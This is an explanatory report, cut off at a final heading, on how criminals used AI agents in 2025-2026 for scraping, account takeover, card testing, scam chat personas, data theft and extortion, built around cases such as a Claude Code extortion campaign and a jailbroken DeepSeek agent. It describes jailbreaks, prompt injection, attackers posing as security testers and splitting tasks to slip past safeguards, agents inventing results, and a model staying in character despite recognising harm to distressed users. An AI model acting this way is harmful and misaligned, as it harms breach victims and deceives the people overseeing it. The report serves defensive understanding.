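# AI agents in cybercrime: automated scraping, data theft and unauthorised payments

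## What an AI agent is and how crime can use one

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool and reading the result. The tools are ordinary software, such as a browser, a command line, a mailbox or a payment service. In 2026 criminals used agents to attack real companies. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who automated more than 100 attacks, compromised 27 organisations and stole more than 600,000 card records. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) traces the figures to the security company Gambit, which put the cost at about $25 a scan. Two months later a second security company found an attacker's exposed server, and *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (SOCRadar, 2026) reports that agents took 737,793 cards from three payment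 processors. Both counts come from companies that sell security products.

Ordinary people have begun to give AI agents access to their inboxes and bank cards. A criminal who can hide instructions in what such an agent reads may be able to use that agent instead of running their own.

### How an agent works

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal paper on agents and criminal liability, Krook (2026) gives the harmless example of a traveller going from Paris to London. An agent will book the ticket as well as recommend the best train, while other AI systems will only make the recommendation.

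Suppose a user asks for the cheapest train on Friday morning. A program that surrounds the model, which engineers call the harness, passes the request to the model with a list of the tools it may use. The model outputs text naming one tool and how to use it, in this case to open the rail company's site and search for Friday. The harness carries out the search and returns the page to the model. The page shows that the cheapest train has sold out, so the model selects the next cheapest. When a form requires a passport number, the model searches the user's mailbox for it, then pays with the saved card and stops once the confirmation appears. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and the University of Massachusetts on keeping agents within bounds, describes the same cycle in general terms. At each step the model receives the task and the history of its tool calls,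 and it either issues the next call or stops.

The model accesses the web only through the harness, which uses whatever log-ins and cards the user has supplied. What an agent can do therefore depends on its tools and permissions as well as on the model's ability. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page both reach the model as text in the same running record.

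Programs that click through websites are decades old, and most automated attacks have used them. A script for buying the train ticket would follow a fixed list of steps, such as loading a particular address, typing the date in a box and pressing a button. If the rail company moves the button or adds a passport form, the script stops or presses the wrong thing until a programmer repairs it. An agent differs from a fixed script, according to Guo and colleagues, because it revises its behaviour as its observations change.

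Adapting an attack to each target used to take thieves the most work, because no two companies set up their systems in quite the same way and somebody had to study each one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on criminals and spies the company found using its Claude models, describes this obstacle as largely gone. With AI, attackers can easily understand and adapt to unfamiliar systems, including the obscure configurations that once gave their owners some protection.

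A chatbot can explain a task, but a person still has to carry it out. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the key difference lies in the stages between producing text and completing a task. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, describe the degrees between chatbot and agent on a scale that starts at level 0, where one request gets one fixed answer. At level 2, a model uses tools but follows preset logic. At level 3, it plans, acts and reflects with little oversight, and at level 4 it does so continuously and learns as it goes. Systems at higher levels are harder to predict and audit.

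Some definitions of an agent include a lack of supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the word for systems that act "with little to no human oversight". Under that definition, a shopping assistant that asks before every payment would hardly qualify. The loop is a more useful test for studying crime, because the same software can run with close supervision one day and none the next.

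### From prompt to transaction

A prompt is the instruction a user gives to a model. Prompt-to-transaction describes a workflow that runs from a plain-language instruction to a completed payment or account action with little human work in between. The phrase is not an established term, and people in the trade use several similar ones. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, is subtitled "From Prompts to Purchases". Agile Brand Guide's marketing glossary has an entry for *Single-Prompt Purchase*, in which a shopper states a whole need in one instruction and an agent compares options, chooses one and often completes the order. According to the entry, the term describes the buyer's experience more than any fixed technical specification.

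Visa gives a more useful breakdown in four steps: AI recommends, AI initiates, AI transacts, AI orchestrates. In the first step, the system advises the user. In the second, it starts the checkout, but the user still confirms each payment. Prompt-to-transaction begins when the user no longer has to confirm each payment.

Such a workflow is not criminal in itself. Crime with agents takes two forms. With an attacker-run agent, the person who writes the prompt has no right to the account or the money. With a hijacked agent, that person is honest, but somebody else changes what the agent does with the prompt. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) divides the research literature in a similar way, between threats to agents and the use of agents in attack and defence.

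### The attacker-run agent

Here a criminal directs the agent, which gets into the victim's systems without permission by using stolen log-ins or flaws in the victim's software. Sometimes the criminal also steals access to the AI service. Anthropic describes thieves who took a victim's API key, a code that lets a program use an AI service at the owner's expense, and used it to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. These attacks harm the organisation that the agent enters and the people whose records that organisation holds, most of whom will never have dealt with the criminal.

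The criminal also has to get the model to cooperate. Commercial developers train their models to refuse criminal work and watch for accounts that attempt it. A criminal can try a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do what it was trained to refuse, or use an open-weight model, whose parameters (the learned numbers that make it up) anyone can download. Users can run and modify such a model without its developer's supervision. A criminal can also use both kinds of model. Constantin reports that the operator in the Gambit case used Claude, a closed model, alongside DeepSeek and GLM, two Chinese open-weight model families.

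Criminals can also use existing harnesses. Security firms build penetration-testing agents to look for flaws in a system with its owner's permission, but the same software works without that permission. Anthropic found that freely available attack frameworks now reproduce much of the machinery behind a suspected state-sponsored campaign it described in November 2025.

### The hijacked agent

An attacker can hijack an honest user's agent by prompt injection, which adds a task to the one the user gave it. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent treats them as orders. Tiffany and colleagues list web pages, emails and calendar invitations as possible carriers. A model has to work out from the text alone whether an instruction comes from its user, and it sometimes gets this wrong, whereas a person who reads a web page telling them to send money knows that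 the request did not come from their employer. Xu and colleagues call this failure to keep commands separate from data "instruction boundary collapse".

The permissions in this case belong to the user. The attacker needs no password because the agent is already logged in. The agent's owner suffers the first loss.

Tiffany and colleagues illustrate why this is hard to police with an agent that has a tool for sending money. The agent uses the tool properly if the user asked it to refund the person who paid them last week, but if the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, sending money is theft. A fixed rule that allows the tool leaves the user open to theft during the inbox summary, and one that forbids it blocks the refund. The payment may look identical in both cases, so a bank that sees only a valid instruction from a valid account can't distinguish them without knowing what the user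 originally asked for.

There is stronger evidence of attackers running their own agents, which have left behind servers, stolen records and named victims, than of attacks against other people's agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds an extensive academic literature on attacks against agents but relatively few documented incidents in operation, so most of what researchers know about hijacking comes from experiments. There may be few documented incidents because criminals have had easier options, or because victims and banks do not recognise a hijacking when it happens. The refund example makes the second explanation fairly plausible.

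Agents can also do damage when nobody intends a crime. Tiffany and colleagues mention a browsing agent that failed to find what it was looking for, scraped the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Krook considers an agent that receives a lawful goal and commits a crime to achieve it. Such cases raise difficult questions about liability.

### The stages of an attack

A theft by an attacker-run agent passes through up to four stages.

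- **Collecting information.** The agent finds out who is worth attacking and how to reach them. Much of this is scraping, the automated collection of data from websites or apps, which plenty of lawful businesses do as well.
- **Gaining access.** The agent enters a system or an account with a stolen log-in, through a deceived employee or through a software flaw.
- **Taking data.** Exfiltration means copying data out of a system without permission. The owner still has the original, so the loss can go unnoticed for some time.
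- **Making payments or demands.** The criminal turns access into money by paying out of the victim's account, selling the records or demanding a ransom.

Security analysts often divide attacks into finer stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Four stages are enough to trace where the data and money go.

According to Anthropic, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for mass data theft, gathered log-in credentials in bulk and used them to enter company systems. Once inside, they typically went straight to the databases for customer records, then threatened to leak the data unless the company paid. In one breach, of an enterprise software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

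Not every crime uses every stage. A thief may stop at the third stage and sell the records to someone else. A criminal who hijacks an agent can largely skip the second, because the agent's owner has already granted it access.

Anthropic accepts the danger that AI will discover software flaws in great numbers, which is the part of the second stage that public discussion tends to focus on. But it sees a more pronounced danger across the whole sequence, where attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. That seems right for theft in particular. A criminal with a million stolen log-ins already has many ways in, but used to lack the labour to try them, find the valuable records and sort the stolen data.

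### What people expected in early 2025

Little of this had happened by the start of 2025. OpenAI had reported in February 2024 that its models offered only "limited incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks", and a year later Fortune (2025) found security professionals preparing for agents as a future adversary. Shapiro wrote in *Cyberattacks by AI Agents Are Coming* that nobody had yet observed criminals deploying agents at scale.

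The best measurement at the time came from Palisade Research, which had set up a decoy server the previous October to attract and identify AI-driven intruders. Shapiro reports more than 11 million access attempts, with eight possible agents and two confirmed ones. Scripts made almost all the other attempts. The test gave a clear enough picture of background internet traffic, but it revealed little about agents aimed at chosen victims, because a decoy can count only the agents that come across it.

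In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and said that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop". It did, however, expect criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and penetration-testing tools, and to sell the result as a service.

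By October, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that agents rivalled elite human hackers and sometimes surpassed them. In November, Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and had broken into several. Experts had expected fully autonomous attacks in 12 to 18 months, but Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that this timeline had just shrunk. Even so, in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026* one intrusion in which AI had automated 80 or 90% of the work, but no reported attack that AI had run from end to end.

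By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI had executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations in its report. Agents did the reconnaissance, broke in and stole the data, while people set the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic picked these cases as the most notable it had found on its own service, so they are a poor guide to how common such operations are.

Anthropic's cases bear on the NCSC's forecast. People were still involved, as the agency had expected, but they were not always skilled. The cases include a hacktivist with stolen API keys and several unconnected individuals seeking money. Each sustained a campaign against multiple victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

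## Collecting data and operating accounts

Scraping is another job that used to require a programmer. A conventional scraper is a script that finds each fact by its position in a page's code, such as a price in the second column of a table. Like the train-booking script, it fails when the site's owner changes the layout. *Making Failure Safe* (2026), a paper on collecting data from the open web, describes the variety and constant change of websites as the field's central difficulty.

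### Scraping with a language model

A model can find the price by reading the page. It recognises "£40 a night" and "rooms from forty pounds" as prices wherever they appear, so a redesign that would break a script usually makes little difference. The same request also works on sites the user has never seen. Researchers have moved quickly towards this approach. According to *Making Failure Safe*, a review of 91 papers found that 84% had appeared in 2024 and 2025, with a trend from fixed rules towards agents and other methods that interpret a page's meaning.

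*Beyond BeautifulSoup* (Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang, 2026) compared two ways for people with little technical skill to scrape websites using AI. In one, the user asks a model to write a conventional script and then runs it. In the other, an agent moves through the site and extracts the data itself. Agents completed complex jobs from as little as a single prompt, with fewer than five changes. For simple sites with fixed pages, a script written by a model could be easier and faster. A criminal who wants to scrape a million near-identical pages will therefore probably still use a script, but no longer needs to know how to write one.

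Agents have been unreliable. *Making Failure Safe* cites a benchmark of 681 web tasks on which models completed 91.7% of the simple tasks and none of the complex, multi-step ones. The result on complex tasks is a poor guide to agents in 2026, since Anthropic describes criminal multi-agent systems that worked against multiple victims for hours or days. Thieves can also tolerate failure rates that a legitimate data business could not survive.

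### From scattered facts to a profile

A person's employer, home town and opinions may appear on different sites, in different languages and under slightly different names. Scripts have long been able to collect such pages, but an analyst had to read them and decide which facts were about the same person. Models can now do much of that reading.

The clearest examples in Anthropic's September report involve surveillance. One account, which Anthropic linked to a commercial intelligence vendor, gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and received each author's likely location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for every finding. Anthropic banned the account while the system was still a pilot. An Iran-linked actor built an automated system that took an existing list of names and filled in details about hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora.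 A Chinese operation that profiled religious leaders once had many teams of analysts, but with an AI assistant, a single office produced thousands of investigations a month.

These actors wanted intelligence rather than money, so their cases show what profiling with a model can achieve more than how thieves use it. A case closer to ordinary data crime involved a French-speaking hacktivist who, working alone, used Claude to build a search engine for leaked and stolen records. It matched entries from separate breaches and held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and data from justice-system breaches. The hacktivist put it on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a particular political movement.

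A model may merge the records of two people who share a name. This mistake matters little to a criminal who contacts thousands of strangers, but it could matter much more to someone whom the hacktivist's search engine wrongly listed as a member of that movement.

### Lawful, abusive and criminal scraping

Search engines depend on scraping, and so do price-comparison sites. The technique alone rarely shows whether a scraper is doing anything wrong.

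Some scraping is abusive because it harms the site. Akamai's *Securing the Agentic Storefront* (2026), a report from a company that carries and protects web traffic, gives the example of crawlers that collect training data for AI models. They can slow down a shop's website and distort its visitor statistics, and the data may let competitors see its prices almost in real time. Shops still hesitate to block these crawlers, because a shop that does may disappear from AI assistants' recommendations to customers. Whether this kind of scraping is also illegal depends on the country and on how the site controls access.

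Scraping is preparation for a crime when its purpose is to find log-ins to steal, systems to break into or people to defraud, even if the pages are public. Anthropic describes a Russian buyer whose system scraped sellers' marketplaces for the prices of roughly 40 items per tender, as any purchasing department might, as part of an effort to evade European trade controls. The company found this sort of activity particularly hard to identify because each request seemed mundane.

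Scraping can also become data theft. The French-speaking hacktivist found that a platform for managing political campaigns had left a search function exposed, and set agents to query it repeatedly. They extracted about 140,000 records, some of which contained people's political opinions. The agents worked as a scraper does, but the platform had never meant to publish those records.

### The search of 1.8 million Android apps

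Anyone can download a phone app and take apart its code. Developers sometimes leave passwords or access keys in that code so the app can connect to a company's systems.

One French-speaking operator, whom Anthropic places among the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, collected these secrets in bulk. The operator used ten rented cloud computers to download 1.8 million different Android apps from several app stores, unpack them and search their code. The system checked the secrets it found and sent the verified ones to a private chat group, sorted into more than 100 types of source. The operator also collected email addresses belonging to organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, which contributed to a second supply of stolen access tokens (strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password).

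The two collections provided the initial log-ins for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic associates with this operator. The operator also ran a service for searching stolen French data, including a telecoms dataset of about 400,000 records with bank account details. It had exposed a server by writing the server's password into the code, the same mistake the app developers had made. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the group and contacted the authorities and the victims.

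Much of the app search was ordinary software repeating the same steps 1.8 million times, which would have been possible without AI. Anthropic says Claude sped up the group's scanning and break-ins in general. AI probably helped more after the search, when the operators could give an agent a working key and a general goal and let it figure out a system that they often did not understand themselves.

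Security researchers have searched on the same scale for the opposite purpose. TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* describes an investigation of 1.8 million apps in Google's store, focused on those that advertised AI features. It found that most of the Android AI apps still contained secrets in their code, and that hundreds of the databases behind the apps already showed clear signs of automated compromise.

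### How much shop traffic comes from agents

Online shops, hotels and travel companies attract more bots than any other industry on Akamai's network. The company counted more than 17 trillion instances of bot activity against them in 2025, 19% more than the year before. Agents accounted for very little of this activity. AI bots of all kinds made up a "small fraction" of bots across the network, and of the AI bots Akamai identified on commerce sites in the second half of 2025, 71% were crawlers gathering training data and fewer than 0.5% were agents.

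Akamai's report gives 48% as the share of AI-bot traffic that went to commerce sites. Shops may therefore receive about half of the world's AI-bot traffic, as far as Akamai can see it, while AI bots remain a small part of shops' total traffic. Akamai's press release for the report, *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026), instead puts AI bots at 47.9% of all commerce traffic.

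Growth figures need similar care. Kaiserman, Kaye and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Signs of AI-Agent Abuse*, report that the security company HUMAN measured a 6,900% (seventyfold) rise in agent traffic between January and December 2025. According to Computer Weekly, LexisNexis Risk Solutions analysed 116 billion transactions over the same year and found a 450% rise, to five and a half times the starting level. The companies presumably have different customers and define agents differently. Percentage increases are also very large when growth starts from almost nothing.

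All three companies sell protection against fraud or bots, and none of these figures separates criminals' agents from those of ordinary shoppers. Akamai's share is probably too low, because it can include only the agents that the company recognises. But it suggests that, at the end of 2025, older kinds of software still accounted for most automated abuse of shops. Bot activity dropped on most weekends and fell furthest on Christmas Day, a sign that people were still managing much of that software.

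### Opening accounts and taking them over

Criminals often need accounts in other people's names to contact victims, receive money or sell stolen goods. Anthropic found one Russian-speaking actor running what it calls a "fraud account factory". Bots filled in sign-up forms at exchanges and marketplaces, read the confirmation emails and completed automated identity checks. The actor kept the verified accounts for later operations. In a separate scheme, the same actor lured people to fake verification sites and captured their identity documents and logged-in sessions.

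The security company Group-IB warns that agents could in the same way open mule accounts, which are bank accounts that receive stolen money and pass it on. This remains a forecast. Anthropic's case does not quite confirm it, because the questions on a sign-up form are the same for every applicant, so simple bots may have been enough.

Taking over an account usually starts with a password stolen from somewhere else. Many people use one password for several services, so criminals use automated tools to try stolen usernames and passwords on many sites, a long-established practice known as credential stuffing. Akamai attributes the surge of bots at North American travel companies in 2025 to one large attempt to steal customers' log-ins. In the same report, Pam Lindemoen, of a security information-sharing group for retailers and hotels, names inactive loyalty accounts as the biggest target for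 takeovers. Their owners rarely check them, and thieves can spend the points on hotel rooms or goods to resell.

An agent is more useful once it is inside the account, because every shop has its own menus and checkout. Group-IB gave a publicly available agent a log-in and payment details, and told it to enter the account and make a payment. The agent completed the whole process, from prompt to transaction, without further help. This was a controlled demonstration with test data, and the analysts supplied everything that a thief would first have to steal.

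Criminals now also steal accounts with AI companies. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that claimed to sell discounted access to Claude but gave customers answers from a different model. The group's software also stole the customers' Anthropic log-ins to sell to other resellers.

### Testing stolen cards

Stolen card numbers stop working once banks cancel them. Before using or selling a batch, criminals find out which cards still work by making purchases small enough that the owners may not notice. Fraud analysts call this card testing.

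Ordinary software can automate payments with stolen cards. From May 2024, Group-IB saw surges of card payments at two ticket sellers, one of them Taiwan's high-speed railway. At the railway, 98% of the transactions came from devices running browser-automation tools, which software companies use to test websites. The bots tried more than 10,000 stolen cards, most of which had first been identified as compromised in 2022. An extra authentication step, in which the bank asks the cardholder for a one-time code, helped stop most of the payments. Group-IB presents the case as a precedent for the misuse of AI agents, but the attack did not involve any.

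Criminals may not have to test cards themselves. The *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025* from Recorded Future, another security company, says that industrial-scale support services allowed card testing to flourish that year.

The best-documented example involving an agent is tiny by comparison. Kaiserman and colleagues describe an AI browser that tried twice over two days to buy something through an account at an online shop. The agent tried to add eleven different credit cards and to complete payment six times, sometimes only seconds apart. HUMAN's software blocked all the card payments. The agent then bought the goods with the account's loyalty points.

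The company calls this "potential" card abuse. The timing suggested to its analysts that a person was prompting the agent between some of the steps. Eleven cards in quick succession would be odd for an honest customer, but the pattern alone cannot prove that the cards were stolen.

Agents seem unlikely to replace scripts for testing cards in bulk, since that means submitting the same form over and over. The switch to loyalty points is a better example of what an agent could add, because an agent with a general instruction to complete the purchase could find that option on the page even if nobody had planned for it.

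### Conversations with victims

In a romance-baiting scam, the criminal spends weeks or months posing as a friend or lover and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Organised gangs run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025 to learn how far the gangs had automated the work.

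The scam can be divided into three stages: Hook, Line and Sinker. During the Hook, workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who have little money or too many doubts. The Line is the long period of building trust, and the Sinker is the investment fraud itself. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line. Nearly all of that work was scripted text of the kind a language model can produce.

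From late 2024, the researchers also asked insiders about AI. All 34 they interviewed reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers pasted in messages to translate them, improve their tone or get a suggested reply, then pasted the result back into the chat. Some gangs were experimenting with greetings written by models and with software that let one worker answer several victims at once. There were reports of automated first contact, but none of a fully automated Line or of an agent running a whole scam. Insiders said trafficked labour still cost less than the models. They also said gangs gave the Sinker to their most skilled people, because a clumsy attempt to get the money could waste weeks of preparation.

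Most of the 145 insiders were low-level workers who had since left the compounds. They would have known their own daily work but not necessarily what the gangs' software teams were building, although the sample included some AI specialists.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could handle the Line. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners they believed to be human. One partner was an agent that combined two commercial models with software for remembering earlier conversations and restarting them after a silence. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported greater trust in the agent and sent it most of their messages.

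With 22 volunteers, that gap is about six people. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and recommended a different app from the one the agent recommended. An experienced scammer under threat of punishment might well have done better. Even so, the experiment is decent evidence that a model can keep up a false friendship for a week without most people noticing.

Anthropic found the same thing happening commercially in April 2026. A Chinese app studio was running more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles in a user's feed were AI personas. Over two weeks, Claude wrote around 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. The personas had instructions never to admit to being automated and to move each user through a fixed sequence of stages, much like the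 playbooks in the scam compounds.

The studio paid real people to do what the personas could not, such as appearing on live video calls and following users on social media. A smaller model offered these workers three possible replies to choose from. In 2025, Anthropic had reported a similar but smaller business, a bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers to send.

The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

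The case goes well beyond what the 34 insiders had described, because the personas ran long conversations without a worker approving each message. But the studio's fraud was simpler than romance baiting. Users bought coins in the app and spent them on messages and matches as they went along, so the studio made money from the conversation itself. It did not need the senior specialists who take over at the end of a romance-baiting scam, and the case is no evidence that the gangs have replaced those specialists.

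## Breaking in and stealing data

Between the summer of 2025 and the end of 2026, attackers gave AI agents more and more of the work of breaking into systems and finding data worth copying. In the earliest well-documented case, one criminal directed an agent through a series of break-ins. By November 2026, a person with little technical skill could tell an agent in everyday language to steal data.

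### The extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Security researchers call this method "vibe hacking".

The criminal gave the agent instructions that applied to every session. These set out preferred methods and ways of ranking targets, and falsely described the work as security testing that the owners had agreed to. Within those limits, the agent made many of the decisions itself.

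The AI agent began by scanning thousands of systems that let staff connect to an office network from outside, and sorted the weak ones by country and type of technology. Once inside a network, it identified the most important servers, collected passwords and advised the criminal on how to reach more of the system. It also wrote malicious software, and revised it when the first versions failed. It then copied social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents subject to US arms-export controls, and organised them for sale or blackmail.

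This criminal threatened to publish victims' files instead of encrypting them and charging for the key, as ransomware gangs traditionally do. The agent read each victim's stolen financial records to estimate how much it could pay, then wrote a ransom note that cited the victim's finances, number of employees and the regulations it might have broken. Ransoms ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and were occasionally higher. Victims usually had two or three days to pay. The agent also drew up "profit plans", which compared extorting the organisation with selling its data to other criminals or blackmailing individuals named in the records.

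Setting a ransom normally takes someone who can read a balance sheet and guess what would frighten the victim's directors. Here the agent set one for each organisation as part of the same job. Anthropic lists the demands but no payments, so it is unclear how well the agent chose the amounts.

Anthropic has described the agent's independence in this case in two different ways. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He added that one person could now do what might once have taken a team of skilled attackers. But three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be true, because the agent worked on every stage, from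 the first scan to the ransom note, while the criminal directed it throughout.

Anthropic's own investigators discovered the operation on the company's service. They banned the accounts and shared technical details with other companies.

### The espionage campaign

In the suspected Chinese state campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, people left far more of the work to the same agent. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers wanted intelligence, but like thieves, they needed to break in and copy data.

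Human operators started each attack by entering a target. A program then divided the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, none of which was shown the whole attack. The operators also posed as employees of genuine security firms who were testing defences. After that, they mostly just approved each move to the next stage, according to Anthropic.

| Stage | What the agent did | What people did |
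|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and set up the operation |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave the initial direction |
| Breaking in | Found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it, tested the code and reported back | Reviewed the report and approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected log-ins and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the log-ins and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
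| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote notes that let another operator take over | Nothing |

In one example of a break-in, the agent worked for one to four hours and people worked for two to ten minutes. In an example of database theft, the agent worked for two to six hours and people for five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work across the campaign.

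Anthropic based that estimate on the pattern and speed of requests, which reached several operations a second at the busiest times, far too fast for someone typing. However, the company could see only the activity that passed through Claude. The hackers may have spent many hours choosing targets, building the program or studying what they had stolen, and the estimate would not include that work. The percentage is therefore better evidence about the break-ins than about the spying operation as a whole.

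Despite this automation, Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, though the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. At one technology company, the agent searched databases for proprietary information and sorted what it found. The hackers seem to have passed their access to other teams once they had the intelligence they wanted.

The agent also made things up. It reported log-ins that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

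Most of the software the agent used was freely available security-testing software. The group mainly contributed the program that connected it to Claude. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups with fewer resources could mount attacks on this scale, and a case a year later partly confirmed this.

The campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days tracing the operation, banned the accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

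### BabidiGhost's 1,801 orders

*A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) recounts SOCRadar's research on a French-speaking operator, whom SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost, who wanted money but knew little about breaking into systems. Over nine days in November 2026, the operator typed 1,801 orders to an AI agent in misspelled French. One order was for 13 files of 1,000 records each, including bank account numbers. In another, the operator asked whether the agent had any cryptocurrency keys in its memory.

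According to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026), the agent wrote the programs that searched for weak systems, broke into them and copied out the data for an operator who couldn't even find its output files. When a defence stopped the agent, it rewrote its programs and changed its approach without being told to.

BabidiGhost still typed an average of 200 instructions a day, mostly to say what they wanted. The state hackers of 2025, by contrast, intervened rarely and used expert judgement when they did. An agent can evidently make up for a person's lack of technical knowledge while still needing plenty of their time.

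The agent ran on a DeepSeek model, inside legitimate agent software from the American company Nous Research. *Hackersgroep Ghost Hunters steelt de persoonsgegevens van 1,2 miljoen Vlamingen* (2026), by Secutec, a Belgian security company that investigated the case with SOCRadar, says that DeepSeek's model has far fewer built-in safeguards than the best-known commercial services. A jailbreak bypassed most of the safeguards it does have. With the jailbreak in place, the model refused only 41 of the agent's 5,779 requests. This figure doesn't show how often the model would have refused without the jailbreak.

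In September, SOCRadar had documented a more skilled French-speaking crew using the same jailbroken agent. The expertise BabidiGhost lacked therefore came partly from the model and partly from other criminals, who had already done the difficult work of jailbreaking it.

The agent targeted more than 50 organisations and datasets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. They included banks, insurers, payment companies and municipalities. SOCRadar examined 14 of them closely. The agent had breached two and partly breached three. It had failed to breach four, and had only carried out reconnaissance on the other five.

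The agent broke into an insurer through an outdated dashboard program open to anyone on the internet. It found the customer database password that the program stored, copied every table and left a hidden way to restart its own software. It also took about 8.6 gigabytes of municipal archives through a storage system with a weak administrator password. Despite Faisal's headline, these two thefts made up most of the roughly 10 gigabytes that SOCRadar found. The agent found 49 internet addresses belonging to a bank's systems but could not reach any of them, and more than 180 of its attack scripts failed against a cryptocurrency exchange.

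SOCRadar learned all this because the operator had left a folder open to the internet on a server hijacked from a small French business. The folder contained every order, a history of commands and the stolen data. On 14 November, the model's provider revoked the key that connected the agent to the model. The agent went silent, and when Faisal wrote about the case a week later, the operation appeared to have ended.

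### A second server and 1,093 takeovers

The operation had continued. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (27 November 2026) described a second server, where the agent itself had been running. Metabase is a dashboard program that many companies use to look at their own databases. The agent had tried to take over 19,979 copies of it around the world and had succeeded with 1,093 in four weeks, about one in eighteen.

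ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) summarises the rest of the evidence, which runs from 16 October to 25 November. The agent gained full control of the videoconferencing equipment at a United Nations office in Kenya and of the system that manages user accounts at a French local government body. It stole data from a Brazilian state court and from a Belgian provider of waste-management software. There were eleven campaigns in all, with further victims in Denmark, Ukraine, India, China and Indonesia.

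An agent that takes over a dashboard may not steal any data. Whoever controls a dashboard can read every database connected to it, but those databases might hold an insurer's complete membership or a few test tables. Nobody has published a count of how many people's records the 1,093 takeovers made accessible.

After each takeover, the agent created extra administrator accounts to keep its access if the owner changed the password. An organisation that updated the program and chose a new password might therefore have thought it had fixed the problem, even though the intruder could still log in.

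The operator was already using some of the data. The stolen records included insurance members' social security and bank account numbers, which allowed the operator to send them personalised fraudulent messages. In Belgium, 7,647 people received a fake €52 administrative fine that appeared to come from the tax authority. ThreatRoundup reports at least seven captured payment cards. That is very few compared with the amount of data the agent had taken, and suggests that the operator was much better equipped to steal records than to make money from them. The operator could still sell the records to other criminals, who may be better at using them.

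After this second discovery, SOCRadar raised its assessment of the operator's skill from low to low or moderate. It also found that the agent had invented results at least once, as Claude had done for the Chinese group a year earlier. SOCRadar therefore counted only break-ins for which it had other evidence. Anyone who studies a criminal's files needs the same caution, because an agent's report of a successful attack may be wrong or made up.

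The operator sent a last order on 25 November, eleven days after losing the key to the model, and a scheduled task was still running the next day. SOCRadar recommended referring the case to the police.

### The records of 1.2 million people in Flanders

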